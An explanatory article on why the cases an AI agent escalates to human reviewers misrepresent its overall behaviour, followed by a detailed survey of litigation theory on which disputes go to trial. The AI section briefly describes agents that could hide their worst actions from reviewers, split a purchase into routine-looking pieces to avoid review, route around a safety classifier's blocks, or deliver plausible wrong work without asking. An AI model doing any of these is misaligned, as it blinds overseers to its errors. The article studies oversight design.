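# When AI agents predict their overseer: which cases reach human review, and what those cases can show

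## Why can the cases a person reviews misrepresent what an AI agent does?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other software over a network or sending messages to other agents. A busy agent can take more actions than anyone could examine carefully, so often only some cases go to a human reviewer, who approves or rejects them. Passing a case to the reviewer is called escalation, and the reviewer's decision is called the verdict. The overseer is the person or body responsible for the system as a whole, who wants to know how the agent behaves but often has little to go on except the reviewer's verdicts.

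A reviewer's verdicts can all be correct and still give a false picture of what the agent does, because the cases were not chosen at random. A rule, a model or a person with a stake in the outcome selected them.

### How a case reaches a person

The simplest way to select which actions a person reviews is a fixed rule. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked for the user's approval by default before it ran a command or modified a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users could also add rules that always allowed a given kind of command, which then no longer came up for review. Approval during a run is common. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found it in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined as of April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as the directories an agent may access,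 and 14 accepted written policies.

An agent can also decide to stop and ask a question. *SemaClaw* (2026), a framework for personal agents, separates these questions from rule-based approval. An attempt to use a tool that requires consent triggers a permission request, while the agent asks a question when it determines that it lacks information it needs. When Anthropic had a model sort the reasons why Claude Code stopped itself, the most common was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Only 11% of the stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action.

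A second model can instead decide which actions a person reviews. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), an agent system that browses the web and handles files and code, a separate prompt instructs a model to judge whether a proposed action is irreversible or potentially harmful. Sending an email or making a purchase needs a person's approval, but typing a harmless search query does not. When in doubt, the model should call for approval. Claude Code has gone further by replacing permission prompts with a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), this has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026. When the classifier blocks a risky action, the agent looks for another way to proceed. The user learns of the block only if the agent asks for permission, or if the classifier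 blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, which brings back manual approval.

People affected by an automated system's decision, such as a refused loan application or a removed post, can appeal by asking for a human to look again. The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that the reviewer reverses. Appealed cases are also a biased sample, because people contest decisions that hurt them, if they notice and think an appeal is worth the trouble. For example, an applicant who wrongly received a loan has no reason to complain.

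### Why nobody reviews everything

In the largest deployments, AI agents produce far too many transcripts for people to read them all. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what the leading developers disclose about the agents they run internally. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, about one or two in every thousand. After further automated filtering and summarizing, people read about 50 of those, or one in every one to two million transcripts overall. For OpenAI's internal coding agents, the company's reporting implies that between 0.001% and 0.01% of runs went to a person. Pistillo and colleagues note that an incident producing 5,000 flags would take years to clear at 50 a week, although reviewers could probably speed up in an emergency.

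Attention runs out well before that scale. A request to refactor a login module can set off dozens of approval prompts, one for each file write and command, as Wang and colleagues note, and each of them interrupts the developer's own work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that the person answering the prompts usually has a second job, which is to get the task done. That person must follow a dense stream of plans, tool calls and intermediate results, produced faster than anyone can read, while judging each step like an expert. The usual outcome is approval fatigue: people keep clicking and stop reading. (Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, by Anthropic's count.)

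Long tasks make step-by-step approval even less practical. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Pistillo and colleagues also cite an Anthropic figure that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle until a human responds. This delay gives companies a strong reason to escalate less often.

So partial review is the normal condition, and the choice of cases matters a great deal.

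### An example with 10,000 actions

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a month, and 200 of them are unacceptable, meaning a careful reviewer would reject them. The agent escalates 100 actions to a reviewer who never makes a mistake, and the reviewer rejects 50 and approves 50.

| | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Not reviewed | 9,750 | 150 | 9,900 |
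| All actions | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |

The 10,000 actions are the case population, which is everything the system faces, reviewed or not. The 100 actions the person examined are the reviewed sample. The escalation rate is the share of the case population that goes to the reviewer, here 1%. The approval rate is the share of reviewed cases that the reviewer approves, here 50%.

An overseer who looks only at the verdicts sees that the reviewer rejected 50 actions, half of those reviewed. Only 2% of all the agent's actions are unacceptable, so the 50% rejection rate makes its general conduct look worse than it is. But the 50 rejections also understate the damage the agent is doing, because another 150 unacceptable actions went ahead unseen.

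This is called a selection effect, a systematic difference between the reviewed sample and the case population caused by how cases come to be reviewed. Its size here depends on how much more often the agent escalated unacceptable actions than acceptable ones. The agent escalated 25% of its unacceptable actions (50 of 200) and about 0.5% of its acceptable ones (50 of 9,800), so an unacceptable action was 49 times as likely to reach the reviewer. The odds of unacceptable to acceptable actions were 1 to 49 in the case population, and multiplying by 49 makes them even in the reviewed sample. If the agent had escalated both kinds at the same rate, the reviewer would have rejected about 2% of the reviewed cases.

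The overseer cannot work out that ratio from the reviewed sample, because the totals of 200 and 9,800 both include unreviewed actions. From the 100 verdicts, the overseer can conclude only that between 50 and 9,950 of the 10,000 actions were unacceptable. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about how the agent chose, or evidence from outside the sample.

Changes in the rejection rate over time can also mislead. Suppose a new version of the agent acts exactly as before but is better at recognizing its own bad actions, so that 80 of its 100 escalations are unacceptable. The rejection rate rises from 50% to 80%, while the number of bad actions that go through without review falls from 150 to 120. An overseer who judged the agent by its rejection rate would rate the safer version lower. If the agent instead escalated 100 routine actions it was sure were acceptable, the overseer would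 approve every one, and all 200 bad actions would go through without review.

### Stopping bad actions and learning about the agent

The example shows that review has two distinct uses. It can stop a bad action before it does harm, and it can help the overseer learn how the agent behaves in general, to decide whether to trust it with more, retrain it or switch it off.

The agent's selection worked well for stopping bad actions. It put 50 of them in front of the reviewer, whereas 100 actions drawn at random would have contained 2 on average, and about one such draw in eight would have contained none. But the same selection made the raw rejection rate 25 times the overall rate of bad actions. Targeted review is efficient because it concentrates bad cases in the reviewed sample, and that concentration also makes the raw rejection rate a wrong estimate of the overall rate.

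Real audits show how large the concentration can get. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranked automated hiring decisions by an estimate of how much bias had affected each one. Reviewing the top 5% found 55% of all the candidates harmed by bias, while reviewing a random 5% found 6%. A compliance team with little time should therefore work from the ranked list. But harmed candidates are 11 times as common in that top 5% as in the whole pool, so if the team reported the rate among the cases it reviewed as the hiring system's overall rate, it would greatly overstate how often the system harms candidates.

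The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service, has long dealt with this by running two kinds of audit, as *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes. Operational audits target returns that look likely to yield unpaid tax. For research audits, the agency draws about 15,000 returns a year at random within groups of taxpayers and uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid nationwide. It keeps the operational audits out of that part of the estimate. In the paper's simulations, a single system that always picked the most promising returns and estimated the national figure from a model trained on the results collected money well, but its estimates were substantially biased. However, random audits burden many people who have done nothing wrong, and the agency has come under pressure to cut these audits.

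Review can also become worse at both jobs without any drop in the quality of the verdicts. In a simulation in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026), a separate agent audited decisions about who should receive scarce resources. As the load grew, the share of cases it reviewed fell sharply, but the quality of its judgment on those cases barely changed. The auditor was a model, but a person with a fixed number of hours would also review a smaller share of cases as the load grew, and spot checks of the verdicts would not reveal the problem.

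### Why prediction needs no deceit

An agent that is honestly trying to be useful will predict the reviewer, because a good prediction lets it stop asking. The selection effect can therefore arise even when the agent isn't hiding its worst actions from the reviewer, though an agent could also do that.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) models an agent that predicts what the human would decide and estimates its chance, *p*, of being right. The human bears an error cost if the agent acts on a wrong prediction, and a smaller cost of reviewing the case if it escalates. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the error cost, so escalating has the lower expected cost whenever *p* is below 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost). If a mistake costs four times as much as a review, the agent should escalate below 75% confidence and act above it.

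An agent that follows this rule perfectly still sends the reviewer an unrepresentative set of cases, because it escalates only those where it could not tell what the reviewer would say. The 10,000 actions fit this pattern. Suppose the agent was about 50% sure of approval on the 100 cases it escalated and, on average, 98.5% sure on the 9,900 it did not. Even if it estimated its own accuracy perfectly, about 150 bad actions would remain among the 9,900. This could happen without the agent concealing anything, since each of those cases was individually not worth a person's time and the small chances of error added up.

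Reviewers' decisions are often predictable enough for an AI system to anticipate them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data they would let an agent share, then built an assistant to predict their answers. Its predictions matched their answers 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time when it was confident. The assistant had a reasonable aim, which was to spare users repeated prompts. But if such an assistant handled the confident cases and passed on the rest, the user would see only the hard and unusual requests, and the record of the user's answers would cover only those.

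Real agents follow the rule imperfectly and in different ways. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the accuracy at which different models were as likely to escalate as to act. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two small OpenAI models from the same family. Given the same work, these two models would send their reviewers very different samples, so comparing their approval rates would reveal little about which one behaved better. Most models also overrated themselves, in 201 of the 304 combinations of model and condition tested.

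Overconfidence is arguably more worrying, because an agent that does not recognize its error has no reason to ask for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withheld information that agents needed and measured whether they noticed. The frontier models tested in spring 2026 completed 75–89% of tasks when given all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask for it. They typically failed by delivering plausible but incorrect work without asking a question. If a person reviews only the cases an agent asks about, they will never see errors like these.

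An agent can use its prediction of the reviewer's verdict to filter cases and to adapt its behavior. Filtering means choosing which cases to send to the reviewer, as when an agent asks only about the purchases it is unsure of. Adaptation means changing the action itself, or how the agent presents it, as when an agent splits one large purchase into several that each look routine.

Litigation is the best-studied parallel to the problem of judging everything an agent does from the cases that reach review. Parties who can predict how the court will rule tend to settle, and only some disputes go to trial.

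## How does litigation theory explain which disputes go to trial?

If a plaintiff and a defendant expect the same verdict, they can settle for an amount that reflects it and save most of the legal costs of a trial. The economic theory of litigation therefore begins with the question of why any dispute goes to trial. Its oldest answer is that the two sides sometimes disagree about what the court will do.

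In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Priest and Klein (1984) argued that disputes that reach trial are "neither a random nor a representative sample" of all disputes. Close cases go to trial more often than clear ones because the parties are more likely to disagree about who would win. Priest and Klein also predicted that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs would win about half of all trials whether or not the law favored them. That prediction made the article famous, but the argument that tried cases are unrepresentative has held up much better.

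### The price of a trial

Suppose a plaintiff sues for damages of J. Let Pp be the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff will win, and Pd the defendant's estimate of the same chance. A trial would cost the plaintiff Cp and the defendant Cd. Settling would cost them Sp and Sd, which are normally smaller.

The plaintiff expects a trial to bring in PpJ − Cp, and so will accept no settlement below PpJ − Cp + Sp. The defendant expects a trial to cost PdJ + Cd, and so will pay no more than PdJ + Cd − Sd. If the plaintiff's minimum is higher than the defendant's maximum, no settlement suits both sides and the case goes to trial. With C for the two trial costs added together and S for the two settlement costs, this happens when

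Pp − Pd > (C − S)/J.

This is the Landes-Posner-Gould condition, named after the three scholars who developed it in the early 1970s. The left side is how much more optimistic the plaintiff is than the defendant. The right side is the extra cost of a trial as a share of the damages.

For example, suppose the damages are $90,000 and a trial would cost each side $15,000 more than settling. The threshold is then $30,000 ÷ $90,000, or one third. If both sides put the plaintiff's chance at 50%, the plaintiff will accept anything above $30,000 and the defendant will pay up to $60,000, so they can settle. If the plaintiff's estimate is 80% and the defendant's is 40%, the plaintiff wants at least $57,000 and the defendant will pay at most $51,000, so they go to trial. Only the gap between their estimates matters, so a plaintiff who wrongly expects to win will still settle if the defendant makes the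 same mistake.

The model assumes that the two sides always settle when some amount would be acceptable to both. Klerman and Lee point out in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025) that this is much less obvious than the converse, that they can't settle when no such amount exists. People who bluff and hold out for more can miss a deal that both sides would have accepted.

### From facts to probabilities

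Earlier models took the two estimates, Pp and Pd, as given. Priest and Klein derived them from the facts of the case, so their model can explain where disagreement is likely.

In the model, each dispute is a point y on an infinite line. In a negligence case, y could measure how careless the defendant was, with more careless defendants further to the right. A function f describes how common disputes are at each point. The court's decision standard is a point y∗ on the same line. The plaintiff wins every case at or to the right of y∗ and loses the rest. The court makes no mistakes, so the true chance that the plaintiff will win is always 0 or 1.

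Both sides know y∗, but neither knows y. The plaintiff estimates it as yp = y + εp and the defendant as yd = y + εd. The errors εp and εd are independent of each other and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. When σ is small, both sides predict the court well.

Each side knows that its estimate could be wrong and converts it into a probability:

Pp = Φ((yp − y∗)/σ) and Pd = Φ((yd − y∗)/σ),

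where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. A side whose estimate falls exactly on the standard gives the plaintiff a 50% chance. If the estimate is one standard deviation below the standard, the chance is 16%.

If each case had a true probability and the two sides estimated it with errors of constant size, some estimates would fall below 0% or above 100%, as Klerman and Lee note. Placing cases on a line without ends avoids this problem.

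### Why close cases go to trial

An error about the facts changes a side's prediction of who will win much more when the case is near the decision standard than when it is far from it. Klerman and Lee show this with two disputes in which the sides' estimates of the facts differ by one standard deviation. In the first, the plaintiff's estimate is exactly on the standard and the defendant's is one standard deviation below. The plaintiff puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50% and the defendant puts it at 16%, a gap of about 34 percentage points. In the second, the plaintiff's estimate is two standard deviations below the standard and the defendant's is three below. They put the plaintiff's chance at 2.2% and 0.1%, a gap of about 2 points. If a dispute goes to trial only when the gap exceeds one third, the first narrowly qualifies and the second settles.

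*Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Klerman, Lee and Liu, 2018) gives an everyday example. A driver is liable for an accident if the car was going faster than 30 miles per hour, and each side can estimate its speed to within about 5 miles per hour. If the true speed was 50, the driver might estimate 45 and the plaintiff 55, but the driver is liable at either speed. If the true speed was 30, the driver might estimate 25 and the plaintiff 35, so each expects to win.

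The formulas also give the chance of trial for a dispute at any distance from the standard. With the threshold at one third, the results are:

| Distance between the facts and the standard | Chance of trial |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 1 standard deviation (σ) | 15% |
| 2 standard deviations | 4% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.5% |

The first row can be solved exactly. When the facts lie on the standard, Pp and Pd are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that Pp exceeds Pd by more than one third is (2/3)² ÷ 2, or 2/9. So even the closest possible case usually settles, because a trial requires the plaintiff to rate the plaintiff's chances much higher than the defendant does.

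Priest and Klein estimated the threshold at one third because American plaintiffs' lawyers often take a third of the winnings. Klerman and Lee consider this a mistake. Under this arrangement, a client pays the same share whether the case settles or goes to trial, so the fee adds nothing to C − S. The estimate also leaves out the defendant's costs. The threshold affects how many cases go to trial, but close cases are more likely to go to trial at other thresholds too.

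### Why the win rate tends to 50%

The win rate is the share of trials that the plaintiff wins. Three features of the model push it toward 50%. First, a dispute just to the right of the standard is as likely to go to trial as one equally far to the left. Second, as σ shrinks, a dispute has to be closer to the standard to have any real chance of trial. Third, over a short enough stretch of the line, disputes are about equally common on both sides of the standard, even if they are very unevenly spread overall. So when σ is small, plaintiffs win about half of the trials.

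Suppose disputes follow a standard normal curve, as in Priest and Klein's own simulations, and the decision standard is one unit to the right of its center. If every dispute went to trial, plaintiffs would win 16% of them. With the threshold still at one third, the model gives approximately:

| σ | Disputes that go to trial | Plaintiffs' win rate at trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 31% |
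| 0.1 | 1.5% | 46% |
| 0.01 | 0.15% | 49.6% |

As prediction improves, the win rate approaches 50% and trials disappear. For small σ, the number of trials is roughly proportional to σ. At σ = 0, both sides know who will win, so Pp and Pd are equal and every dispute settles. The win rate is then undefined because there are no trials. No real court can therefore reach the 50% limit, and a court that still holds many trials may have a win rate far from it.

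### Five separate hypotheses

Priest and Klein supported their claims with graphs and simulations, and later writers often conflated the claims. Klerman and Lee distinguish five. More than thirty years after the original article, Lee and Klerman (2016) supplied the missing proofs in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, showing which claims follow from the model.

| Hypothesis | Claim | Is it true in the original model? |
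|---|---|---|
| Trial selection | The disputes that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes. | Yes |
| Fifty-percent limit | If the stakes are equal, the win rate approaches 50% as σ approaches zero. | Yes |
| Fifty-percent bias | If the stakes are equal, the win rate at trial is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial. | For small σ; otherwise it depends on how disputes are spread |
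| Asymmetric stakes | As σ approaches zero, the side with more at stake wins more than half of trials. | Yes |
| No inferences | The win rate reveals nothing about the legal standard or the people who apply it. | Generally not |

The proofs of trial selection, the fifty-percent limit and asymmetric stakes need only mild assumptions about how disputes are spread. The spread must be continuous, with no sudden jumps, and positive and bounded everywhere, though continuity and positivity matter only at the decision standard, where the remaining trials come from. The results hold whether the two sides know the spread or ignore it when they estimate their chances. Lee and Klerman also proved that the spread does not affect the win rate in the limit.

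The fifty-percent bias concerns ordinary conditions, where σ is not close to zero, and requires further assumptions. Suppose plaintiffs would win 55% of all disputes, but most of their winning cases lie just to the right of the standard while the losing ones lie far to the left. Trials would come mainly from the winning cluster, so the win rate at trial could rise well above 55%. Lee and Klerman proved that the bias holds at every σ if the two sides ignore the distribution of disputes and that distribution is symmetric and logarithmically concave, which rules out separate clusters. A normal distribution meets both conditions. The hypothesis also cannot apply if plaintiffs would win exactly half of all disputes.

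Stakes are unequal when a verdict matters beyond the damages. A manufacturer that loses a product liability case may face more lawsuits and a worse reputation, so it has more to lose than the plaintiff has to gain. In a patent case, the plaintiff may have more at stake, because a ruling that the patent is invalid would end its claims against everyone else. If the plaintiff stands to gain αJ and the defendant stands to lose J, the condition for trial becomes αPp − Pd > (C − S)/J. The cases most likely to go to trial then lie slightly to the side of the standard that favors whoever has more at stake.

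A large difference in stakes can lead to trial even when both sides agree on who will win. In the $90,000 example, suppose a win would be worth $135,000 to the plaintiff, and both sides are certain that the plaintiff will win. The plaintiff will accept no less than $120,000 and the defendant will pay no more than $105,000. No settlement satisfies both, so they go to trial. When α is this high, the plaintiff's win rate approaches 100% in the limit.

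### When one side knows more than the other

In Priest and Klein's model, the two sides are equally well informed, and neither learns anything from the other's offers. Critics object that if the sides shared what they knew, they might agree about the case and always settle. Lee and Klerman answer that it is unclear whether any bargaining procedure could get both sides to reveal their views truthfully. But from the mid-1980s, most theorists moved to models in which one side has private information and the bargaining follows explicit rules. These models generally lead to different conclusions about which disputes go to trial.

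In a screening model, such as Lucian Bebchuk's from 1984, the less informed side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose the defendant knows the chance, q, that the plaintiff will win, while the plaintiff knows only how q varies across cases. A defendant facing a demand of x will pay if x is no more than the expected judgment, qJ, plus the defendant's trial costs. Defendants who are likely to lose therefore settle, and those likely to win go to trial.

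If damages are again $90,000, trial costs each side $15,000, settling costs nothing, and q is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the plaintiff's best demand is $75,000. A higher demand would collect more from each defendant who paid, but it would send too many cases to trial. Defendants with at least a two-thirds chance of losing pay the $75,000, and the rest go to trial. Plaintiffs would win half the cases if every case were tried, but they win only a third of the trials that take place. The cases that go to trial include the plaintiffs' weakest, and in that respect the result is the opposite of Priest and Klein's.

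In a signaling model, the better informed side makes the offer. Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde developed the standard version in 1986, for cases that differ in the size of the damages. Klerman and Lee later adapted it to cases that differ in the plaintiff's chance of winning. A defendant with a strong case makes a low offer, and a defendant with a weak case would like to copy that offer to appear strong. The plaintiff prevents this by rejecting low offers more often than high ones, which makes low offers risky for a defendant who would probably lose at trial.

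Gelbach (2016), in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate*, gives the resulting chance of trial as 1 − exp(−(1 − q)/K), where q is the plaintiff's chance of winning and K is the combined cost of a trial divided by the damages. If K is one third, a case goes to trial 26% of the time when the plaintiff has a 90% chance of winning, 78% at a 50% chance, and 93% at a 10% chance. The chance of trial changes gradually, without the sharp cutoff in screening, but the defendant's best cases are again the most likely to go to trial.

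If the plaintiff has the private information, the predictions of both models reverse, and the plaintiff's strongest cases go to trial. Hylton (1993), in *Asymmetric Information and the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, predicted more generally that plaintiffs would win less than half of trials in areas of law where defendants are better informed, more than half where plaintiffs are, and about half where neither side is better informed.

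In the model in Hylton's (2000) *An Asymmetric Information Model of Litigation*, people first decide whether to take the care that the law requires. If a dispute follows, the defendant knows whether he or she took that care, but the plaintiff does not. Innocent defendants make low settlement offers, and guilty ones sometimes do the same. The plaintiff cannot tell the two apart and rejects some of the low offers. Because guilty defendants settle more often, innocent ones are overrepresented at trial. Plaintiffs therefore generally win less than half of trials if courts are equally likely to err in either direction, but they can win more than half when the stakes are low and most people break the rules.

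The model also implies that cases go to trial only when some people obey the law and others do not. If everyone obeys, or no one does, the plaintiff has nothing to be uncertain about. When a court begins to hold more innocent defendants liable by mistake, this can lower the plaintiffs' win rate rather than raise it, if guilty defendants respond by settling more often. The remaining trials then involve a larger share of innocent defendants, and even an error-prone court clears many of them.

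The screening model also differs from Priest and Klein's in how the win rate changes as trials become rarer. Waldfogel's *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation* (1998) uses this difference to compare the two kinds of theory. If trials come from honest disagreement, the win rate should move toward 50% as the share of cases tried falls. If trials come from private information, it should move toward 0% or 100%, because only parties who expect to win refuse to settle. In the screening example, raising trial costs to $36,000 a side cuts the share of cases tried from two thirds to a fifth, and the plaintiffs' win rate falls from 33% to 10%.

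### Why any win rate is possible

Shavell (1996), in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*, used a screening model to reject the claim that plaintiff win rates at trial tend toward 50%. Suppose cases are equally split between weak and strong, and only defendants know which kind they face. At trial, plaintiffs would win 20% of weak cases and 80% of strong ones. With damages of $90,000 and trial costs of $15,000 a side, the plaintiff does best by demanding $87,000, the most that a defendant in a strong case would pay. Defendants in strong cases settle and those in weak cases refuse, so only weak cases go to trial and plaintiffs win 20% of them.

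The win rate at trial is the plaintiff's chance of winning a weak case. If that chance were 40%, plaintiffs would win 40% of trials. Depending on the mix of cases and on which side has the information, the model can produce any win rate. Shavell also showed that, whatever the win rate at trial, plaintiffs might have won the settled cases at any other rate. In the example they would have won 80% of them, which no one could infer from the trial results alone.

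Shavell attributed Priest and Klein's 50% win rate to both sides in their model being equally and accurately informed. Gelbach found that equal and accurate information does not by itself produce that rate. Any win rate remains possible even when the two sides' beliefs follow the same distribution and become almost perfectly accurate, and the Landes-Posner-Gould condition determines which cases go to trial. This does not contradict Lee and Klerman's proof, which relies on a particular account of how the two sides' errors arise.

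Gelbach also showed that if stakes and costs can vary from case to case, a generalized version of Priest and Klein's model can reproduce the pattern of trials and verdicts from any other litigation model. So someone who knows nothing about stakes and costs cannot use records of which cases were tried and who won to rule out the Landes-Posner-Gould condition.

### When both sides have private information

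It is unrealistic to assume that one side knows everything and the other only the averages. Klerman and colleagues give the example of an employee who sues for discrimination after losing a job. The employee knows more about how the supervisor treated them, and the employer knows more about how the employee's work compared with coworkers' work. Each also knows something about what the other knows best, so their views of the case will tend to agree.

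Klerman and colleagues kept Priest and Klein's assumptions that disputes lie along a line and that each side estimates the true facts with some error, but added explicit bargaining. Each side also infers what the other has probably seen. In most versions of the model, close cases are still more likely to go to trial and extreme ones to settle. The win rate, however, depends on how the two sides bargain.

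If the plaintiff makes a take-it-or-leave-it settlement demand, plaintiffs win more than half of trials. A plaintiff with poor evidence asks for a sum so low that every defendant accepts it, which keeps most weak cases out of court. With a court that never errs, the plaintiff win rate was 68% in one set of calculations. Under other assumptions about the court and the bargaining, it ranged from 55% to 80%. If the defendant makes the offer instead, defendants win more than half of trials. As prediction improves and σ approaches zero, the spread of disputes stops affecting the win rate, but the side that makes the offer still wins more often. The limit returns to 50% if a coin toss decides who makes the offer, both sides have the same trial costs, and the court is equally likely to err either way.

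The fifty-percent limit can also hold when the two sides submit secret figures to a neutral party. If the plaintiff's demand is no higher than the defendant's offer, the case settles at the average of the two, and otherwise it goes to trial. When the sides have equal costs and bargain equally hard, and the court errs equally in both directions, the win rate approaches 50% as prediction improves. But this procedure has many equilibria. In one, the plaintiff demands the same large sum whatever the evidence, and defendants refuse whenever their own information favors them. Extreme cases then go to trial, and plaintiffs win far fewer than half of them.

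### What nearly all the models share

Trial selection, the first of the five hypotheses, does not depend on who has the information or how the sides bargain. In all of these models, a party's view of the likely verdict affects whether the case settles, so the cases that go to trial differ from those that settle. Klerman and Lee know of only one model without a selection effect, which they developed with Eric Helland in 2018. The direction of the effect varies by model, with close cases going to trial in some and the better informed side's strongest cases in others.

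The win rate is a poor guide to which of these is happening. A 50% rate can come from close cases, but in a model by Daniel Friedman and Donald Wittman it also appears when trials are cheap and extreme cases go to court, because strong cases for plaintiffs offset strong cases for defendants. Close cases can also produce a win rate high enough to suggest that plaintiffs bring strong cases to trial. In the trials for which Klerman and colleagues calculated a 68% rate, most cases were close, and those that slightly favored the plaintiff were more likely to last until trial than the other close cases.

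Scholars still dispute whether anyone can learn about the law from win rates. Priest and Klein thought not, because they believed that real courts were near the limit. They knew that only about 1% of American cases went to trial and inferred that the rest settled. But judges dismiss or decide many cases before trial, and Klerman and Lee put the real settlement rate closer to two thirds. Away from the limit, selection reduces the effect of legal changes on win rates but does not eliminate it.

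The better the two sides predict the court, the less an observer can learn from its verdicts about the standard it applies. Suppose disputes follow a normal curve, and the decision standard moves from one unit right of center to the center, so that plaintiffs would win 50% of all disputes rather than 16%. If σ is 0.5, the win rate at trial rises from 31% to 50%, and an observer could well notice. If σ is 0.1, it rises only from 46% to 50%, which is easy to mistake for chance.

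Even this assumes that the mix of disputes stays the same when the law changes. Gelbach considers Klerman and Lee too optimistic because the conditions that make win rates informative are hard to check, and models that meet them look much like models that do not. The direction of a change in win rates can also mislead. Lee and Klerman report that when both sides know the distribution of disputes and predict the court very accurately, a change in the law that favors plaintiffs can lower the share of trials they win.

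## Do plaintiffs win half of the cases that are tried?

Usually they do not. Many researchers have checked how often plaintiffs win at trial, and Klerman and Lee report that nearly all found a rate other than 50%. American plaintiffs win less than half of trials in many kinds of cases. J. Mark Ramseyer and Minoru Nakazato (1989) found that plaintiffs in Japan won about 80% of lawsuits over fatal car accidents. Chang and Hubbard (2018), in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, analyzed 476,709 civil cases from Taiwan, where plaintiffs won all or part of their claim in roughly 85% of judgments.

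These results rule out a universal 50% win rate. Priest and Klein made the narrower prediction that the win rate would approach 50% as both sides became better at predicting the court, provided the two had equal stakes. To test that prediction, or the more basic claim that trials are an unrepresentative sample of disputes, researchers need to know more than who won.

### Why the prediction is hard to test

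A court at the fifty-percent limit would have no trials to count, so researchers can only study courts at some distance from it. The settlement rate roughly indicates that distance, because parties who predict the court well should settle most of their disputes. The American rate is about two thirds, but Klerman and Lee note that rates elsewhere are often 20% or lower. In Taiwan it was 24%, even though Chang and Hubbard counted every suit that a plaintiff withdrew as a settlement. Most courts are therefore probably far from the limit, so a win rate of 30% or 80% in one of them is not evidence against the fifty-percent prediction.

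The fifty-percent bias hypothesis applies to ordinary courts, but testing it requires knowing how often plaintiffs would have won if every dispute had gone to trial. Researchers almost never know this, because settled cases have no verdicts. A 30% win rate at trial would support the hypothesis if plaintiffs would have won 10% of all disputes, and count against it if they would have won 40%.

Both hypotheses also assume that the two sides have equal stakes, but court records rarely show what those stakes are. Researchers usually have to guess them from the type of case, for instance by assuming that a doctor accused of malpractice has more to lose than the patient has to gain.

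Such guesses can reconcile the theory with almost any result. Ramseyer and Nakazato suggested that their 80% win rate arose because the two sides differed in legal costs and aversion to risk. They may have been right, but choosing an explanation after seeing the win rate does not test the theory. Gelbach proved that a generalized version of the model can reproduce any pattern of trials and verdicts, which makes the problem worse. Chang and Hubbard responded by deciding not to explain away a result with differences in stakes, information or case strength unless they had a reason in advance to expect those differences.

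In 1990, Theodore Eisenberg tested the 50% hypothesis by comparing actual win rates across American federal districts and types of case with the pattern that coin tosses would produce. If every trial were a fair coin toss, most groups of 100 trials would have win rates between 40% and 60%. The actual rates did not match the pattern, and Eisenberg rejected the hypothesis. This is good evidence that federal trials are not all coin tosses. It would refute the limit hypothesis only if those courts were already close to the limit and the parties had equal stakes.

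### Are win rates closer to 50% where trials are rare?

A better test compares many groups of cases. If the limit hypothesis is right, win rates should be closer to 50% in groups where few cases go to trial, even if no group is near the limit.

Waldfogel (1993; journal version 1995), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, compared trial rates with plaintiff win rates across judges and types of case in the American federal courts. Where only about a tenth of cases went to trial, plaintiffs won close to half of the trials. Where trials were common, win rates ranged from near 0% to near 100%. Win rates therefore moved toward 50% from both directions as trials became less common, whereas a factor that simply favored plaintiffs or defendants would have pushed them all the same way.

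Waldfogel also fitted Priest and Klein's model to the judges' records. The estimates implied that tried cases were unrepresentative of filed ones and that outcomes were harder to predict in tort cases, which concern injuries and other civil wrongs, than in contract or property cases. These conclusions are reliable only if the model is, because Waldfogel inferred the uncertainty from trial rates and win rates. In a related test in 1999, Peter Siegelman and Waldfogel used separate measures of stakes and uncertainty to predict settlement and win rates, and found mixed support for the model.

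Models with one-sided private information predict that the plaintiff win rate will move toward 0% or 100% instead. In *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation*, Waldfogel compared early and late stages of federal cases. Win rates were lopsided early, as they would be if one side knew more, but moved toward 50% later. A plausible reason is that American procedure lets each side demand documents and testimony from the other before trial. This process, called discovery, should remove much of the private information.

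Taiwan has no broad discovery, so parties there should be able to keep information private for longer, which makes it a harder test of Priest and Klein's theory. Chang and Hubbard grouped cases by court procedure, level of court, region, subject and year, then measured how far each group's win rate was from 50%. When a group's settlement rate was ten percentage points higher, its win rate was about 2.2 points closer to 50%. Without debt collection cases, the figure was 1.2 points.

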